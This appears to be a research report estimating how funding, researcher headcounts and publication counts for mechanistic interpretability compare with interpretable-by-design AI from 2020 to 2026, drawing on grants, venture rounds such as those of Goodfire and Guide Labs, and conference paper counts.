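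In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, invited proposals specifically for interpretability research, with budgets of $300,000 to $1 million and a deadline of 26 May. Projects must help detect or prevent deceptive behaviour by language models, and their methods should outperform ones that don't look inside the model. The call excludes sparse coding work that doesn't test whether it improves monitoring or steering, and the use of interpretability for scientific discovery.

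These conditions favour the pragmatic research that DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards. They don't rule out by-design work, since the call allows researchers to fine-tune models to make them easier to monitor, but most of its examples start from an existing model. Successful applicants can choose computing time instead of money to buy it, so a total in dollars would leave out the value of that time. Schmidt Sciences calls the programme a pilot that could lead to a "significantly larger investment". It planned to notify applicants in the summer, but its news list showed no awards from the call as of late October.

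As with AISI's programmes, it is unclear how much of Schmidt Sciences' broader funding goes to interpretability. By mid-2025, Schmidt Sciences had awarded more than $10 million to 27 AI safety projects, an average of about $370,000 each, with no breakdown by topic. Its second 2026 call, on the science of trustworthy AI, offers up to $5 million per project. Some of that money will probably go to interpretability.

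The best prospect for new funding for interpretable-by-design AI is CLARA, a DARPA programme that combines machine learning with automated logical reasoning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists medical decisions and supply chains as possible uses and gives 17 April 2026 as the deadline for proposals. Each team can receive up to $2 million, according to Granted AI, a site that tracks funding calls.

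Like Safeguarded AI, CLARA uses proofs, but it also requires that people be able to follow the system's reasoning. DARPA defines assurance in this programme as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on logical building blocks that experts have checked. At least the logical part of such a system would be interpretable by design, although a neural network inside it could remain opaque. One maximum-size award would raise the by-design total from $100,000 to $2.1 million and cut the ratio from 157 to 7.5.

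## Venture funding

Startups have raised far more money for interpretability than charities and public agencies are known to have granted. Startups sell shares to venture capital firms in rounds, usually a small seed round followed by a larger Series A and Series B. One investor, called the lead, generally negotiates the share price. Companies tend to publicise how much they raise but seldom how they spend it. Goodfire accounts for most of the total in mechanistic interpretability, and Guide Labs for most of it in interpretable-by-design AI.

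### Goodfire's three rounds

Goodfire, a San Francisco startup, reverse-engineers trained networks and sells access to its tools. In 2024 it announced a $7 million seed round backed by Lightspeed Venture Partners. The funding database StartupIntros (2026) lists three rounds totaling $207 million. Subtracting the seed round and the $150 million Series B leaves $50 million for the 2025 Series A. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire that year, its first direct investment in another startup.

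Goodfire's Series B dates from 5 February 2026, according to Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026). B Capital led the round, and the new investors included Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropic organisation also funds interpretability research. Torrence gives the company's total funding as $209 million instead of $207 million in the Bloomberg report *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

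Investors are funding applications of interpretability as well as the study of circuits. Goodfire's announcement of the round, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, describes a platform that lets customers examine a model, change its behaviour and monitor it in use. In one project, Goodfire used interpretability tools to guide a language model's training and halved its rate of hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact. In another, its researchers reverse-engineered a biological model built by the company Prima Mente and found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire says it still invests in basic research, but doesn't say how much.

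Goodfire's value may have risen sharply since February. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The companies did not agree on a sale. According to IT之家's Chinese article *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent, with several AI developers as customers, might be worth more in the long run. In November, OpenAI announced that Goodfire researchers would work inside OpenAI, analysing its models during training.

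### Guide Labs and Steerling-8B

Guide Labs has raised a $9.3 million seed round led by Initialized Capital, with Y Combinator among the other investors. Its main research output so far, Steerling-8B, applies the concept bottleneck idea to an eight-billion-parameter language model.

The model divides its internal representation of a text into three parts. One part holds about 33,000 concepts that its makers defined and labelled for training, another holds about 100,000 concepts that the model found by itself, and a third, the residual, holds whatever is left. The model then adds up their contributions to score each possible output token:

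score of a token = contributions of known concepts + contributions of discovered concepts + contribution of the residual.

Because this last step is a plain sum, a user can see exactly how much each concept contributed to a word and strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

The design would explain little if most of the information went through the residual. On text kept out of training, Guide Labs found that concepts supplied over 84% of the contribution to each token. Removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. However, the 84% includes discovered concepts, which make up about three quarters of the total and have no labels in advance, so somebody still has to work out what they mean, much as a mechanistic researcher does with the features of an ordinary model. The computation that turns text into concepts also remains hard to read, as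 it does in the x-ray model.

Steerling-8B outperforms LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B, two models from 2023, on an average of seven benchmarks despite using less training compute, but it is far behind the best models of 2026. For investors, the more important question is whether the approach would work in a larger model. Guide Labs reports in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that both capability and interpretability improved as it increased training compute by three orders of magnitude. This is evidence against the common assumption that interpretability always reduces performance, although it doesn't cover models as large as those the leading companies sell.

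Sources give different dates and totals for Guide Labs' funding. The company's blog dates the seed announcement to 17 November 2024, but Chowdhry (2025), in *Guide Labs: $9 Million Seed Funding Closed*, reported the round in December 2025, and StartupIntros (2025) gives 4 December 2025. These are almost certainly the same round, since the lead investor is the same and StartupIntros lists the company's total funding as $9.5 million. Counting it twice would double the by-design total. The job site Simplify understates the company's total funding at $130,000. It also lists 11–50 staff, while another company directory lists eight.

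### Smaller and harder cases

Resect AI, based in Washougal, Washington, announced $25 million in early funding in September 2026. Its software monitors a language model's internal activity as the model writes and changes that activity to prevent hallucinations. GeekWire reports that the company has 30 employees and plans to have 50 by the end of the year. Resect's work counts as mechanistic interpretability under a broad definition because it deals with the internals of models that others have trained. A stricter definition would include it only if the software also traces how a hallucination arises.

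The totals below exclude two other firms, Leap Labs and Tilde. Figures in the 2024 agenda review imply that Leap Labs received at most $195,000 in equity investment, too little to change the totals much. There is no confirmed amount for Tilde. If it had raised $10 million, counting that as mechanistic funding would increase the mechanistic total by only about 4%, but counting it as by-design funding, because of Tilde's work on architectures, would more than double the by-design total.

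Conjecture, an alignment research startup that is also difficult to classify, received roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. Its launch announcement from April of that year, *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup*, names investors including Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison and Sam Bankman-Fried, but gives no amount. A total of $25 million also circulates, but Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — Total Funding Raised* (2026) marks it as unverifiable because the web page cited for it contains no funding information.

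Conjecture initially aimed to scale up alignment research in general. It later adopted cognitive emulation, the plan behind its "cognitive software". *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* describes the intended system as "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The main total excludes the company's 2022 funding because investors provided it before Conjecture adopted this plan.

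### Totals by year

The remaining rounds give these totals:

| Year | Mechanistic | By design | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7 million (Goodfire) | $9.3 million (Guide Labs) | 0.75 |
| 2025 | $50 million (Goodfire) | None found | Undefined |
| 2026 | $175 million (Goodfire $150 million, Resect $25 million) | None found | Undefined |
| **Total** | **$232 million** | **$9.3 million** | **25** |

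In 2024, interpretable-by-design AI raised more venture funding than mechanistic interpretability, but each field had only one seed round, and the result depends on the date of Guide Labs' $9.3 million round. If that round is dated to December 2025 instead, the 2024 ratio of mechanistic to by-design funding is undefined and the 2025 ratio is 5.4. The total over several years is the same either way, so it is more reliable than any single year's figure.

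The total depends mainly on one transaction, Goodfire's Series B. Without it, the mechanistic side would have $82 million and the ratio would fall from 25 to 8.8. Leaving out only Resect would lower the ratio to 22. If Guide Labs raised $150 million, the ratio would fall to 1.5 with no immediate change in either field's number of researchers.

The by-design column is also more likely to be missing companies. A firm that sells readable models to banks or hospitals may describe itself as a credit-scoring or medical company, and investors and journalists may not label it as interpretability. Adding one more funding round the size of Guide Labs' would halve the ratio.

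### From money raised to annual spending

A valuation is the price of a whole company, calculated from what investors paid for part of it. StartupIntros describes Goodfire's valuation as "post-money", meaning it includes the new investment. On that basis, investors paid $150 million for 12% of a company worth $1.25 billion. Goodfire received the $150 million, and the other $1.1 billion is the calculated value of the shares that everyone else already held. A takeover price would not count as research funding either, because it would go to Goodfire's shareholders. If OpenAI had bought the company for $5 billion, adding that sum to the mechanistic column would have raised the ratio to about 560.

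The money a company raises usually has to last for years, and only part of it pays for research. Goodfire raised its Series B less than a year after its $50 million Series A, so it may well have had much of the earlier money left. Resect plans to use its $25 million for sales and hiring as well as research and development. Guide Labs must have spent some of its money building Clarity, a product launched in June 2026 that shows users which part of a prompt is responsible for an output.

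Estimating a year's research spending therefore requires assumptions about how long the money will last and what share goes to research. If Goodfire spent its Series B evenly over 36 months, starting in February 2026, it would spend $4.17 million a month, or $45.8 million in the eleven months to the end of 2026. If half of that went to research, research spending would be $22.9 million. Spreading the round over two years instead of three would raise this to $34.4 million, and spreading it over five years would lower it to $13.8 million. Estimates based on the same announcement can therefore differ by a factor of 2.5, even with the research share held at half.

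A simpler version of the method can fill the gaps in the yearly ratios. If companies spend a third of each round in the year they raise it and a third in each of the next two years, the result is:

| Year | Mechanistic spending | By-design spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.3 million | $3.1 million | 0.75 |
| 2025 | $19.0 million | $3.1 million | 6.1 |
| 2026 | $77.3 million | $3.1 million | 25 |

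These figures include all spending, not just research. The ratios would be the same for research alone if both sides spent the same share of their money on it. The trend is clearer than in the table of rounds because Guide Labs can keep spending in years when it raises nothing. But the 2026 figure assumes that Goodfire has greatly increased its spending, which nobody outside the company can check. The assumed spending already looks high for 2025, at about $655,000 for each of the 29 FTEs McAleese's table lists for Goodfire. EleutherAI's grant came to about $110,000 per FTE a year. Computing, sales staff and higher salaries could explain part of the gap, and unspent cash could explain the rest.

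The final training run for Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' interpretable model, cost an estimated $112,000, or about 1% of the company's seed round. The estimate uses a common rule of thumb that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. With 8 billion weights and 1.35 trillion tokens, Steerling-8B would need about 6.5 × 10²² operations, or 45,000 chip-hours if a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The estimate assumes a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. The full cost was certainly higher, since this leaves out concept labelling, failed attempts and smaller experiments. At this scale, salaries probably cost Guide Labs more than the final training run. A model with ten times as many weights and ten times as much training text would cost a hundred times as much to train, about $11 million, which is more than the company has raised.

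### Companies that do both kinds of work

Goodfire increasingly wants to influence how developers train models as well as study the trained models, an approach it calls "intentional design". Some of this work is still mechanistic. For example, its project on hallucinations used interpretability to improve a model's answers, but there is no indication that the model became easier to interpret. Goodfire has also invited a few organisations to commission "custom, interpretable, frontier models", and building those would be interpretable-by-design research.

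Moving even part of Goodfire's funding to the by-design side would change the ratio substantially, because Goodfire has so much more money than Guide Labs. If Goodfire spent a tenth of its Series B on building interpretable models, $15 million would move. The totals would become $217 million for mechanistic interpretability and $24.3 million for by-design work, and the ratio would fall from 25 to 8.9. If it spent a quarter, the ratio would be 4.2. Goodfire has published no breakdown, so the whole round has to be counted under its main business, but the resulting ratio of 25 could easily be several times too high.

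When a company changes direction, the money it raised can stay in the category that fitted it when the round closed, since later events don't change what investors paid for, but its spending should be classified by the work it did each year. If Conjecture spent its roughly $10 million evenly over 2022 to 2024 and worked only on cognitive emulation from 2023, it would add $3.3 million a year to by-design spending in 2023 and 2024. The 2024 ratio would then fall from 0.75 to 0.36. That is the largest possible fall on these assumptions, because Conjecture was also developing Verbalize, a transcription tool, and not all of its cognitive software would count as interpretable by design.

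Goodfire's work at OpenAI creates a further risk of double counting. If OpenAI pays for the work, the payment is revenue for Goodfire, not venture funding. An estimate of spending could include the same researchers' salaries twice, once in Goodfire's budget and again in OpenAI's payments to Goodfire. Counting only the employer's costs, or counting each researcher only at the company that employs them, avoids this.

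## Papers and academic researchers

University researchers seldom raise venture capital, and many don't appear in lists of AI safety organisations, but they do publish papers. A count of papers therefore includes people the other methods miss, especially those who build interpretable models. It also includes a lot of research that belongs to neither field, because "interpretable" is a common word in titles and abstracts.

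### Research groups outside the safety lists

Tong Wang, an assistant professor of marketing at Yale, was an invited speaker at the Interpretable AI Workshop, held in December 2024 at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Someone compiling a list of AI safety organisations would have little reason to look in a marketing department. The workshop's organisers wanted models that doctors, courts and lenders could check, and warned that post-hoc explanations may be unfaithful. Researchers with those aims usually describe their work by its application or by the type of model, such as generalised additive models, rule lists or concept bottlenecks.

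Cynthia Rudin's group at Duke, one of the best known in interpretable-by-design AI, works on rule lists and on prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing parts of it with examples learned in training. Rich Caruana at Microsoft Research works on generalised additive models and other "glassbox" models. Caruana (2024) argues in *The Unexpected Success of GlassBox Learning with Tabular Data* that such models need not be less accurate than opaque ones on tabular data, and that people can correct the models' mistakes and spot bias more easily.

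Research on concept bottlenecks is spread over more groups, many of them in Europe. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) cites recent work by teams around Kristian Kersting, Isabel Valera and Giuseppe Marra. Some of Marra's co-authors organised a workshop on the subject in 2024 with Mateja Jamnik and others.

Author lists give a rough idea of how many people are involved. The figures below come from one or two papers per group and, for the concept network, the list of workshop organisers:

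| Group or network | Main type of model | People named |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin | Rule lists, prototype networks | 4 |
| Caruana | Generalised additive models | 5 |
| Marra, Jamnik and collaborators | Concept-based models | 12 |
| Kersting | Concept-based models | 6 |
| Julia Vogt | Concept bottlenecks | 4 |
| **Total** | | **31** |

These 31 people are a small sample of the by-design field, but they far outnumber the 4 FTEs that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* implies for it. Some of them also work on other subjects, including post-hoc explanation. If each spent a fifth of the year building interpretable models, they would add 6.2 FTEs, and the ratio in that count would fall from 29.5 to 11.6. If all 31 did this full time, the ratio would be 3.4.

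Safety lists miss whole universities as well as single groups. *AI safety*, a page of publication statistics from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts 646 English-language articles on the subject from Carnegie Mellon from 2019 to 2024, 588 from Tsinghua University and 494 from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. McAleese's table includes only one Chinese group. ETO must define safety much more broadly than McAleese does, so these articles can't simply be added to the count, but even a small fraction of them would represent many researchers.

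### How to count papers

A count of mechanistic interpretability papers depends on the search terms used. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe two errors they ran into when searching for work on the subject. "Exclusion" happens when a relevant paper doesn't use the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". Researchers who train probes, for instance, may never call their work mechanistic. The other error, "broadness", happens when the phrase turns up in unrelated work. In medicine and biology, a "mechanistic" model represents a physical process, so a search of PubMed, a medical database, returned papers such as one that combined machine learning with mechanistic models of brain tumours. As a compromise, they settled on "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning".

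No single search phrase covers interpretable-by-design research. A search for "interpretable by design" would miss most of it, and a search for "generalised additive model" would return thousands of papers by ecologists and epidemiologists who use the method routinely but don't study interpretability. A careful search would need a separate term for each family of models and a person to read the results.

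Researchers must also choose a database. Web of Science, which indexes journals and conference proceedings, gave Kowalska and Kwaśnicka accurate but sparse results for mechanistic work, partly because so much of that work appears on blogs and forums. Scopus, a similar database, let them include preprints. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) did not use keyword searches of databases, and instead collected 80,814 papers that five leading conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2017 and 2025. The conferences were ACL (language), CVPR (images), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (general machine learning). This method excludes the papers about brain tumours, but it also excludes medical journals, where many interpretable models appear.

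Anyone counting papers has to remove duplicates, because the same work can exist as a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper, sometimes under three titles. In its call for papers, the 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop welcomed papers that ICML had already accepted and papers under review at NeurIPS, so adding the workshop's papers to those of the two conferences would count some projects twice.

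Each remaining paper needs a category, and reviewers define the categories differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a literature review, includes circuit analysis, sparse features and steering vectors, which change a model's internal activity to alter its behaviour. It excludes classical machine learning models and methods that treat the network as a black box. Separating papers that develop methods from papers that only use them is also useful. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of explainable AI, makes this distinction and identified 49 papers that applied or evaluated a method without introducing one.

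Khanbayov and Kurban automated this step with software that extracted key phrases from each paper's title and any author-supplied keywords, then matched them to a fixed vocabulary. The results depend on how broadly one defines a topic. The label "reinforcement learning" alone covered about 595 papers in 2025, but including sub-topics such as "deep reinforcement learning" brought the total to about 1,202. The label "mechanistic interpretability" may likewise miss papers whose titles and keywords mention only "circuits" or "sparse autoencoders".

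Finally, the papers have to be sorted by year. Publication dates lag behind the research because conferences accept work months before they take place. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* came out in January 2025 and already cites several ICLR 2025 papers, which report research done in 2024 or earlier.

### What the published counts say about each year

No study seems to have counted both kinds of research with the same method, so a comparison has to combine several sources. The concept bottleneck column in the table below is a minimum, because it counts a paper only if it appeared at one of the five conferences, has "concept bottleneck" in its title, and is cited in the survey of self-interpretable networks. A dash means there is no published figure.

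| Year | Mechanistic interpretability, five conferences | Concept bottlenecks, same conferences | "Mechanistic interpretability", Web of Science | "Interpretable artificial intelligence", Web of Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 1 | – | 12 |
| 2022 | – | 2 | 3 | – |
| 2023 | 13 | 2 | 9 | 51 |
| 2024 | 27 | 6 | 23 | 64 |
| 2025 | 100 | 3 (ICLR only) | – | – |

Mechanistic interpretability grew quickly by either measure. The number of conference papers on the topic rose almost eightfold in two years, while the total number of papers at those conferences rose 63%, from 12,121 to 19,800. The topic's share therefore rose from about 0.1% to 0.5%. Some of this growth must come from the relabelling that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe.

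There is no comparable figure for 2026. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest the topic could reach 300–500 papers a year by 2027. Steady growth to that level would mean roughly 170–220 papers in 2026, but this is a projection from a single year of very fast growth. In their test on past data, only 27% of the topics their method flagged as fast-growing went on to triple.

The numbers in the by-design column are too small to show a reliable trend. At the five conferences in 2024, 27 papers were labelled mechanistic interpretability and at least 6 were on concept bottlenecks, so the first set was at most 4.5 times as large as the second. The 27 omits mechanistic papers with other labels, and the 6 omits papers on prototype networks, additive models and rule lists, as well as any concept bottleneck papers that the survey didn't cite.

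Web of Science has figures for both "mechanistic interpretability" and "interpretable artificial intelligence" in 2023 and 2024. There were fewer mechanistic papers in both years, but the ratio of mechanistic to interpretable papers rose from 0.18 to 0.36. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define interpretable AI as models that are transparent in themselves, but not all authors who use the phrase follow that definition.

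The comparison depends heavily on the search phrase. A search for "interpretable machine learning" returned 960 papers for 2024, up from 4 for 2014. That is about 42 papers for each of the 23 mechanistic ones. But many of the 960 probably describe an ordinary opaque model trained on scientific or medical data and then explained with SHAP, which is a post-hoc method.

The Web of Science figures for "mechanistic interpretability" are uncertain. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report a total of 24 papers as of 17 April 2025, but their separate figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to 35. They don't explain the difference. They may have run the searches on different days, with records added to the database in between.

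### Safety papers from three AI companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, from January 2022 to July 2024, on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or be misused on a large scale. They found 80 papers by searching the companies' websites by hand and using a program to find preprints with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it to the category that fitted best, using a language model as a check.

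Delaney et al. counted 19 papers on mechanistic interpretability, or 24% of their total. Only research on improving human feedback had more, with 31. They give a slightly different total in their discussion of interpretability, where they attribute 12 of "17" papers to Anthropic.

The 17 is probably left over from an earlier version of the study, which excluded some papers because of a bug in the code. If the correction only added papers, Anthropic wrote 12 to 14 of the 19, and DeepMind and OpenAI together wrote the other five to seven.

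The interpretability share may be higher in published papers than in the companies' actual research. Delaney and colleagues note that companies have little reason to keep interpretability work secret, whereas a paper on defences against attacks could help attackers. On the other hand, the study counted only papers, which would exclude informal notes such as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*.

None of the study's categories covers interpretable models. The category with the closest name, "safety by design", has two papers (3%) and consists of guaranteed-safe AI, attempts to define concepts such as agency mathematically, and emulation of the human brain. The ratio of 19 to 2, or 9.5, therefore doesn't measure work on interpretable design. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to have little incentive to work on alternatives to deep learning, because the resulting systems may be simpler and less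 capable, at least at first. Companies could have the same doubts about interpretable models.

Arb Research's 2025 Shallow Review gives more recent figures and includes authors outside the companies. For a single year, it lists 33 papers on reverse engineering, 44 on sparse coding, 3 on causal abstractions and 9 on model diffing. These are the four most clearly mechanistic agendas, and their total of 89 papers is close to the 100 that Khanbayov and Kurban found at conferences in 2025. The agreement is partly luck, since safety researchers selected the review's papers, while Khanbayov and Kurban counted keyword matches. The review lists 202 papers across all fourteen interpretability agendas and 13 under "Safety by construction", but none of the 13 is in a category for transparent models.

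### Workshops as a second measure

Workshops are smaller meetings attached to conferences, and they often feature a subject before it becomes common in the main programme. Khanbayov and Kurban excluded them and acknowledge that this may undercount new topics. The available figures measure different things:

| Workshop | Subject | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable AI, NeurIPS 2024 | Both kinds of research | 30 contributions on the schedule |
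| Explainable AI, IJCAI 2024 | Explanation in general | 37 submissions, 25 accepted |
| BlackboxNLP 2025 | Internals of language models | 28 full papers |
| Mechanistic Interpretability, NeurIPS 2025 | Mechanistic | Over 600 attendees |

The attendance figure comes from *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the 2026 event. It is about three times the "couple of hundred people" that Nanda estimated for the whole field a few months earlier. Many attendees must have been curious visitors from elsewhere at NeurIPS, so attendance is better evidence of interest than of the number of researchers. For comparison, the IJCAI Workshop on Explainable Artificial Intelligence had just over 100 people registered for its in-person day, but it was part of a different conference and included post-hoc methods.

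The number of accepted papers is a better measure of research, although workshops on interpretable models rarely separate mechanistic from interpretable-by-design work. At the Interpretable AI Workshop, Nanda gave a talk on sparse autoencoders and David Bau joined Rudin and Caruana on the panel. In *Workshop on Human-Interpretable AI*, Ciravegna, Espinoza Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) invited both interpretable-by-design and post-hoc approaches. The workshop's *Accepted Papers* include a prototype-based graph model and a study using LIME to explain robot path planning. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* include a test for sparse autoencoders, a mechanistic method, but the workshop has always welcomed other ways of analysing language models.

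These figures can't form a yearly series for 2020 to 2026 because the mechanistic workshop began only in 2024. It also moved between conferences (ICML in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML in 2026), so changes in its size would partly reflect the size of the host conference.

### From papers to full-time equivalents

To compare papers with the earlier headcounts, one can estimate how much work they represent:

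FTEs = papers per year × authors per paper × share of a year that each author spends on the paper.

*Interpretable AI* (Srinivas, Moshkovitz and colleagues), the schedule for the 2024 NeurIPS workshop, lists 150 names on 30 contributions. This gives an average of five names per contribution for the second term, though the median is four and one contribution has 25. The third term, the average share of a year that each author spends on a paper, is a guess. If the lead author spends half the year on a paper and the other four spend an eighth each, the average share is 0.2 and each paper takes one person-year.

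The formula gives 100 × 5 × 0.2 = 100 FTEs for the 100 mechanistic papers at the 2025 conferences, close to the 118 in the organisation count. The estimate would rise to 200 if each author spent 0.4 of the year on the paper, or fall to 80 using the median of four authors per paper.

The formula adds a share for each paper a person writes in a year, so it counts prolific authors as several full-time people only if the shares are too high. But it leaves out failed projects, papers no conference accepted, and time spent on software or supervision. The IJCAI workshop rejected 12 of 37 submissions. If every rejected submission took as much work as an accepted one and never appeared elsewhere, the estimate would have to rise by almost half.

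Two checks suggest that one person-year per paper is too low for some mechanistic work. At that rate, Anthropic's 12 or so papers in 31 months, or 4.6 a year, would mean 4.6 FTEs, but its interpretability team grew from at most seven people at the start of 2023 to 18 by June 2024. The 33 reverse-engineering papers in Arb Research's catalogue would mean 33 FTEs, but the catalogue's own estimate is 100–200. The gap could mean that each paper takes three to six person-years, that the catalogue lists a third or less of the relevant papers, or that its FTE estimate is too high.

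### The ratio when all interpretable models count

For the wide count, the most useful by-design source is the set of 960 papers on "interpretable machine learning" from 2024. Suppose that 10% of them develop interpretable models and the rest apply existing methods or explain opaque models. That makes 96 papers, or 96 FTEs at one person-year each. The table compares them with the 100 mechanistic conference papers from 2025 and changes one assumption at a time:

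| Assumption | Mechanistic FTEs | By-design FTEs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 | 96 | 1.04 |
| Time per author doubles on both sides | 200 | 192 | 1.04 |
| Time per author doubles for mechanistic papers only | 200 | 96 | 2.1 |
| Number of mechanistic papers doubles | 200 | 96 | 2.1 |
| By-design share of the 960 doubles to 20% | 100 | 192 | 0.52 |

The comparison uses 2025 for mechanistic interpretability and 2024 for interpretable models, which favours the mechanistic side because it was growing quickly. It also counts mechanistic papers from only five selective conferences but by-design papers from a whole database, which favours the by-design side. For 2024, Web of Science lists 23 mechanistic papers and 96 on interpretable models, a ratio of 0.24, but it misses much of the mechanistic literature.

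The ratio is almost certainly lower in the wide count than the 29.5 found in the narrow count. If papers of both kinds took the same amount of work, a ratio of 29.5 would mean only about seven by-design papers a year, even with 200 mechanistic papers. The five conferences had at least six papers on concept bottlenecks alone in 2024, and that figure excludes all other types of by-design model and all journals.

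Assuming 100 mechanistic papers, the ratio would reverse and by-design research would be larger if more than about 10% of the 960 papers developed interpretable models. The threshold would be 21% if all 202 papers in Arb Research's interpretability section were counted as mechanistic. A reversal is plausible because many statisticians and medical researchers build interpretable models, but someone would have to read and classify a sample of the 960 papers to confirm it.

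Most of the papers behind such a reversal would be about tabular data, medical records and images. The middle count would change much less, because its academic side covers only language models. Some concept bottleneck papers are about language models, including two at ICLR 2025 (one on models that design proteins), but they are a small part of a literature that began with x-rays and photos of birds.

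## The ratio from 2020 to 2026 and its margin of error

The table below compares the available estimates, which use different units and cover different years. Each cell gives the mechanistic figure, then the by-design figure, with the ratio in brackets. The last column counts papers, and the others count people. An empty cell means nobody has published the figures needed for an estimate.

| Year | Narrow, by organisation | Narrow, by agenda | Middle | Wide (papers) |
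|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 and 0 (undefined) | | | |
| 2021 | 1–40 and 0 (undefined) | | | |
| 2022 | 13–57 and 0 (undefined) | | | |
| 2023 | 29–65 and 0 (undefined) | 80 and 11 (7) | | 9 and 51 (0.18) |
| 2024 | 52–118 and 1–4 (30–52) | 100+ and 1–10 (at least 10) | 47–50 and 1–7 (7–50) | 23 and 64 (0.36) |
| 2025 | 118 and 4 (30) | 100–360, no by-design entry | 126–200 and 4–10 (13–50) | 100–200 and 96–192 (0.5–2) |
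| 2026 | | | | |

The organisation column comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Its ranges for 2021 to 2024 reflect two alternative assumptions, either that each organisation always had its present size or that it grew linearly from one person. In the agenda column, the by-design figures for 2023 and 2024 are the estimates for Conjecture's cognitive emulation work.

The 2024 figures in the middle column use Anthropic's estimate of 50 full-time positions, of which up to three count as work on interpretable architectures, plus one to four people at Guide Labs. For 2025, the lower mechanistic figure is the organisation count plus eight DeepMind researchers, and the upper one is Nanda's "couple of hundred people". The by-design figure is Guide Labs' headcount, with or without the six researchers who wrote OpenAI's paper on sparse models. The by-design figures in this column are too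 low because nobody has estimated how many academics build interpretable language models.

The wide column's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Web of Science searches. Its 2025 figure compares mechanistic conference papers with an assumed share of the 2024 papers on "interpretable machine learning". Much of the jump from 0.36 to around 1 therefore comes from the change of method.

Columns with a wider boundary should have larger totals, but the middle count for 2024 has at most 50 mechanistic researchers, while the narrow agenda count has more than 100. This is probably because Anthropic counted only full-time positions.

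The 2026 row is empty because the latest counts broken down by topic are for 2025. Only the venture funding figures include 2026, and they give a ratio of 25 for that year if companies spend each round evenly over three years.

### Zero divided by zero

The narrow ratio for 2020 is undefined because the organisation count is zero on both sides that year. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is the oldest organisation with the interpretability label. DeepMind, OpenAI and EleutherAI all existed by 2020 and together have 50 FTEs in the table, but under other labels. Both kinds of research were already under way in 2020, when Chris Olah was working on circuits at OpenAI and Koh and colleagues published their concept bottleneck paper.

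From 2021 to 2023, the table lists researchers in mechanistic interpretability but none in interpretable-by-design AI. The zero for 2023 depends entirely on the founding date the table gives Guide Labs, so that year's figures don't reliably show an enormous ratio.

Under the wide count, by-design research was probably the larger field in 2020. DARPA's Explainable AI programme was still running, and a rough extrapolation from one of its contracts suggests the programme spent about $10 million on interpretable models over its last 16 months, or $7.5 million a year. Even a quarter of that would have paid for seven or eight researchers at $250,000 each a year, when the whole mechanistic field was, in Wiblin's words, "a handful of researchers".

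### The effect of a small denominator

Adding four people to the by-design side of the 2025 organisation count cuts the ratio from 29.5 to 14.8, while adding them to the mechanistic side instead raises it to 30.5. Either way, the combined total grows by only 3%. Halving the ratio from the mechanistic side would require removing 59 people.

This means that a better count of mechanistic researchers would hardly improve the ratio. Suppose the true mechanistic total is within a factor of 1.5 of 118, the true by-design total is within a factor of 3 of 4, and the two errors are independent. The ratio is then uncertain by a factor k, where

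(ln k)² = (ln 1.5)² + (ln 3)².

This gives k = 3.2 and a range of about 9 to 95. A perfect count of mechanistic researchers would lower k only to 3 and narrow the range to 10 to 89. Both starting factors are guesses, but a factor of 3 is plausible for the by-design side, since Y Combinator's profile of Guide Labs lists nine people and the table lists four.

The agenda estimates for 2024 are even less precise. With at least 100 FTEs on reverse engineering and 1–10 on cognitive software, the ratio is at least 10 and has no upper limit. The lower limit depends on how one classifies the 10+ FTEs that *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists for rebuilding trained networks in a verifiable form. If there were exactly ten and all counted as by-design researchers, the by-design total would be 11–20, and 100 mechanistic FTEs would give a ratio of 5 to 9.

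The 2025 estimate uses Arb Research's "Safety by construction" heading as a stand-in for by-design research. The ratio is between 3 and 78 if all fourteen interpretability agendas are counted, and between about 1 and 17 if only reverse engineering is counted.

The stand-in also produces a very different funding ratio. The 2024 review lists more than $10 million in public funding for guaranteed-safe AI in 2023–24, against $4.6 million for the five interpretability entries with dollar amounts, which would put the ratio below 0.5. The main table leaves the stand-in out because little of that work involves models that people can read.

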